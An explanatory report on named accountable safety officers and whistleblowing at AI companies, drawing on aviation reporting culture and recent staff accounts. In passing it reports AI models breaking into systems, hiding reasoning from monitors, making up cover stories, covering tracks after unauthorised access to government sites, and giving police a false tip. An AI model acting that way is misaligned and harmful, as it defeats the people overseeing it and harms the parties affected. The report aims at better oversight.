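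In the Netherlands, incident reporting fell after a prosecution. In 1998 the crew of a Delta Air Lines jet abandoned take-off in Amsterdam because a Boeing 747 was being towed across the runway. The authorities prosecuted three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Eurocontrol, the agency that coordinates European air traffic, blamed the case for a 50% drop in incident reports, according to Moxon in the aviation news service FlightGlobal. The Dutch air traffic agency also linked a change in reporting to the prosecution, according to a separate FlightGlobal article.

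The prosecution alone seems to have silenced people, even without any punishment, which is worrying for supporters of personal penalties. British investigations into senior managers have often lasted years and ended without a penalty, and a similar investigation of an AI company's officer could also silence the staff whose reports became the evidence. Sentencing more senior people doesn't avoid the problem. After a runway collision in Milan in 2001, an Italian court gave long prison sentences to a controller and three administrators. FlightGlobal thought the message to everyone else in the business was to "not improve, but keep your head down".

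Rules and equipment can apparently also improve safety when reporting doesn't improve. A later article in FlightGlobal covers an independent study that found European air traffic management had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. Eurocontrol attributed the exception to the lack of just culture protection in most countries. AI companies also have automatic records, and Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching transcripts, without waiting for anyone to report them. But a transcript won't show that a manager pressured someone to skip a test.

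Managers may not realise how little their staff tell them. In the United Kingdom, non-punitive reporting is a cornerstone of air traffic safety, according to Paylor (2007). In the same issue of AeroSafety World, the acting chief operating officer of the American air traffic organisation said it had "a very strong safety culture", while a safety representative of the controllers' union said it practised "a blame and punishment culture". The union had its own interests, but anyone who asked only the executive would not have learned of the problem.

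### What gets written down

Personal accountability tends to produce more paperwork, as some British banks and Korean building firms complained. The extra paperwork can improve the record, or it can just help officers excuse their decisions. If an officer writes "I doubt this test would catch a model that was hiding its abilities", colleagues and successors can learn from it, but an opposing lawyer can also use it, so it is often safer for the officer personally to write something vague.

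The Danish approach suggests a way to avoid this problem. Under that law, according to the conference paper, the authorities may use the information in a report only for analysis aimed at making aviation safer, and may not use it to prosecute the person who filed it. An AI company can't grant immunity from prosecution, but it could promise not to discipline anyone for honestly recording a doubt before a decision. The board could also treat a file that records no doubts as suspicious.

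It also helps if people who know what happened can read what the company claims happened. Under its scaling policy, Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, it had to share them with all staff who had regular security clearance. Those staff now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic gave the reasonable explanation that some of the information is very sensitive and the company is growing, but fewer people can now check the full report against what they saw.

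### Anthropic's channel for reporting noncompliance

In an account of its voluntary commitments, Anthropic says staff can speak up through an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its scaling policy. Anyone using the anonymous channel can choose the recipient, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer.

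Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any problems it confirms, keep a record and protect the person who made the report from retaliation. It gives the board a quarterly update on every report, including those it could not substantiate. The update is an important safeguard because the officer is responsible for carrying out the policy and so has an interest in concluding that nobody broke it. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.

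If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one of the people who receive it must be a board member, but this may not make the process very independent. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) that complaints about the officer, then Jared Kaplan, went to Anthropic's president. Because the president, Daniela Amodei, also chairs the board, the current rule would apparently still allow complaints to go to her alone, even though she appears to be the officer's manager. An employee might well prefer an outside director, and Anthropic could name one of the two outsiders on the board's safety and risk committee to receive these complaints.

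Anonymity also has limits. An outside service, NAVEX, handles the anonymous reports, but if only three people knew about a skipped test, the officer can guess who complained. AIWI cites American figures that give staff some reason to hesitate. The whistleblower had first complained inside the company in 75% of successful cases at the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2021, and in 95% of the retaliation cases the commission documented. These figures describe different groups, so they allow only a rough comparison, but if the groups were the same, people who complained internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the regulator. The difference is partly unavoidable, since an employer can hardly retaliate against someone it doesn't know has complained.

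Outsiders know very little about how often people use Anthropic's channel. AIWI noted that the company had informally shared some information about this in a review with METR, and urged it to publish figures regularly. Anthropic does not appear to have done so. Figures alone would also be hard to interpret without knowing what the reports were about. Even when Anthropic confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, its policy says only that it "may" tell the public.

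At the end of 2025, OpenAI was its only major competitor that had also published a whistleblowing policy. By AIWI's count, four of the six major AI companies had not.

### What staff at AI companies have said

Staff have been more forthcoming with journalists. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and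 some feared that executives would put profits first.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. It said it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

Staff at Anthropic share the fears of staff at OpenAI, which has no equivalent of Anthropic's officer. This does not show that the officer makes no difference, because Mills does not report how common the fears are at each company, and they might have been worse at Anthropic without the officer. Many of the fears also concern things that the companies' rules allow. A noncompliance channel is for reporting breaches of the policy, so an engineer who thinks the policy itself is too weak has no breach to report.

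Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher named Marks as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is hard to reconcile with the complaint that executives are out of touch, though both may be true of different people. The disagreement matters because naming an officer is partly a way of getting bad news to the top. If senior people already know the news and carry on because of commercial pressure and less responsible competitors, as Marks explains it, they need somebody with the power to stop them rather than better information.

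Accounts from people who resigned from Anthropic are mixed. Jacob Coxon left in September 2026 after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). But he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". His favourable remark deserves some weight because he gave up money to leave, though he had only four months to observe the company. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, was less reassuring in February. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" but gave no examples, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

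David Robinson makes the most direct argument about culture. He helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches before resigning in the autumn of 2026. Financial Express' *Not nearly careful enough* quotes him saying that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws". He objects to OpenAI's habit of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear, and wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

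Robinson's experience is a warning against expecting much from a job title. He had a senior safety role and helped write the rules, but still felt unable to change how the company worked. However, he could not delay a launch on his own. Nuclear power and aviation, the industries he admires, combine their safety culture with personal licences and named managers. His argument is therefore a case against appointing an accountable officer without changing the pace of work, rather than against having one at all.

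### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI has also had a dispute about whether its staff can speak freely. In early October 2026, it said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, including in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, they were Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and all three had recently posted publicly about AI safety. In September, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

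The three then warned OpenAI's board and safety bodies in an open letter that the dismissals could discourage colleagues from speaking openly, as reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI said that the dismissals were unrelated to raising concerns, that it had never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described.

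Outsiders can't tell who is right, and many people inside OpenAI probably can't either. A just culture allows a company to discipline people who knowingly break an important rule, and leaking secrets could qualify. But whether colleagues speak up will depend on what they believe happened. OpenAI could reassure them by having someone outside management, such as a member of the board's safety committee, review any dismissal of a person who has recently raised a safety concern. The reviewer would report whether the company normally enforces the rule it cited.

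### Has anyone measured the effect?

No study appears to measure how a named accountable officer affects safety culture at an AI company. The interviews and resignations can't substitute for one, because journalists hear mostly from people who are worried enough to talk, and the public hears little from staff who raised a problem, saw the officer fix it and went back to work. Stelling and colleagues compared twelve frameworks and found that only Anthropic's documented such a post, and one company is not enough for a comparison. Nobody seems to have surveyed Anthropic's staff before and after the post was created.

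Companies could start collecting better evidence now. The table proposes four measures that an outside auditor could check.

| Measure | How to count it | Possible sign of a good officer | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per hundred staff | All safety reports in a year, including mistaken ones, divided by staff numbers | An early rise, with fewer of them anonymous | More reports may mean more breaches |
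| Time from detection to escalation | Hours from the first alert or suspicion until the officer or a deputy knows | A shorter typical time, and fewer very long ones | Staff may delay recording that they suspected anything |
| Share of breaches the company disclosed itself | Breaches the company made public first, out of all those that became public | A high share | Breaches that nobody discloses don't count |
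| Decisions the officer delayed | Releases, tests and training runs that the officer stopped, postponed or changed, and any overrides | Some delays, with reasons | A well-prepared company may need few |

The number of reports requires the most careful interpretation. In one set of Eurocontrol figures, about half the participating countries had reporting rates at least ten times lower than the highest, and they were very unlikely to all be ten times safer. AIWI would also like companies to track how many people report anonymously, how many suffer retaliation and how satisfied they are with the process. A falling share of anonymous reports would be a good sign, since people who trust the officer have less reason to hide their names.

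An audit can help show whether a rise in reported breaches reflects better reporting or worse behaviour. Suppose staff report 12 breaches in a year. Auditors then search the company's records without seeing those reports and find 10 breaches, 6 of which staff had also reported. If staff reported the same 60% of all breaches, there were about 20 (12 ÷ 0.6), including four that neither group found. Suppose that a year later staff report 16 breaches, including 80% of the ones the auditors find. The estimated total is still 20 (16 ÷ 0.8), so reports have risen by a third because staff are reporting a larger share of breaches.

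Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. They won't quite be, because both groups will easily find the obvious breaches, so the true total will be higher than the estimate. With so few breaches, the percentages will also fluctuate from year to year, so a board should look for a trend over several years.

Timing is easier to measure, and companies already have some of the dates. After its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic disclosed when it found the tip and when it told the police, but not whether or when the Responsible Scaling Officer learned of it. To test how fast problems are escalated without waiting for a real breach, a company could plant harmless faults, much as security teams send staff fake phishing emails. For instance, it could leave a dummy connection open in a test network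 and time how long the officer takes to hear of it.

Anthropic has a good record on disclosure for the four break-ins by its models that it has announced. Its own searches found all four, though it began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. Outsiders sometimes report an incident before the company does. In early October, according to The Standard, the security firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI's agents had covered their tracks after gaining unauthorised access to government websites. If OpenAI had not already made that public, it would lower the share of incidents that the company disclosed first.

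The number of delayed decisions is the closest measure of the officer's own effect. Anthropic has announced that it delayed training a recent model, but has not said whether the officer asked for the delay, the chief executive ordered it, or the security team wasn't ready. It could settle this by adding a sentence to each risk report. An officer who has delayed nothing in three years may have excellent colleagues or no influence. A board could find out which by privately asking staff whether they had ever changed a plan because they expected the officer to refuse it.

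A company that wanted stronger evidence could introduce the duty in stages. It could first make the officer accountable for the operating limits of half its testing teams, chosen at random, and add the other teams six months later. Auditors could compare the two groups during those six months. The result would be rough because the groups would be small and the teams would hear about the change from each other. The company should apply the same basic safeguards to both groups throughout, because it would be hard to justify leaving a known danger in place for an experiment.
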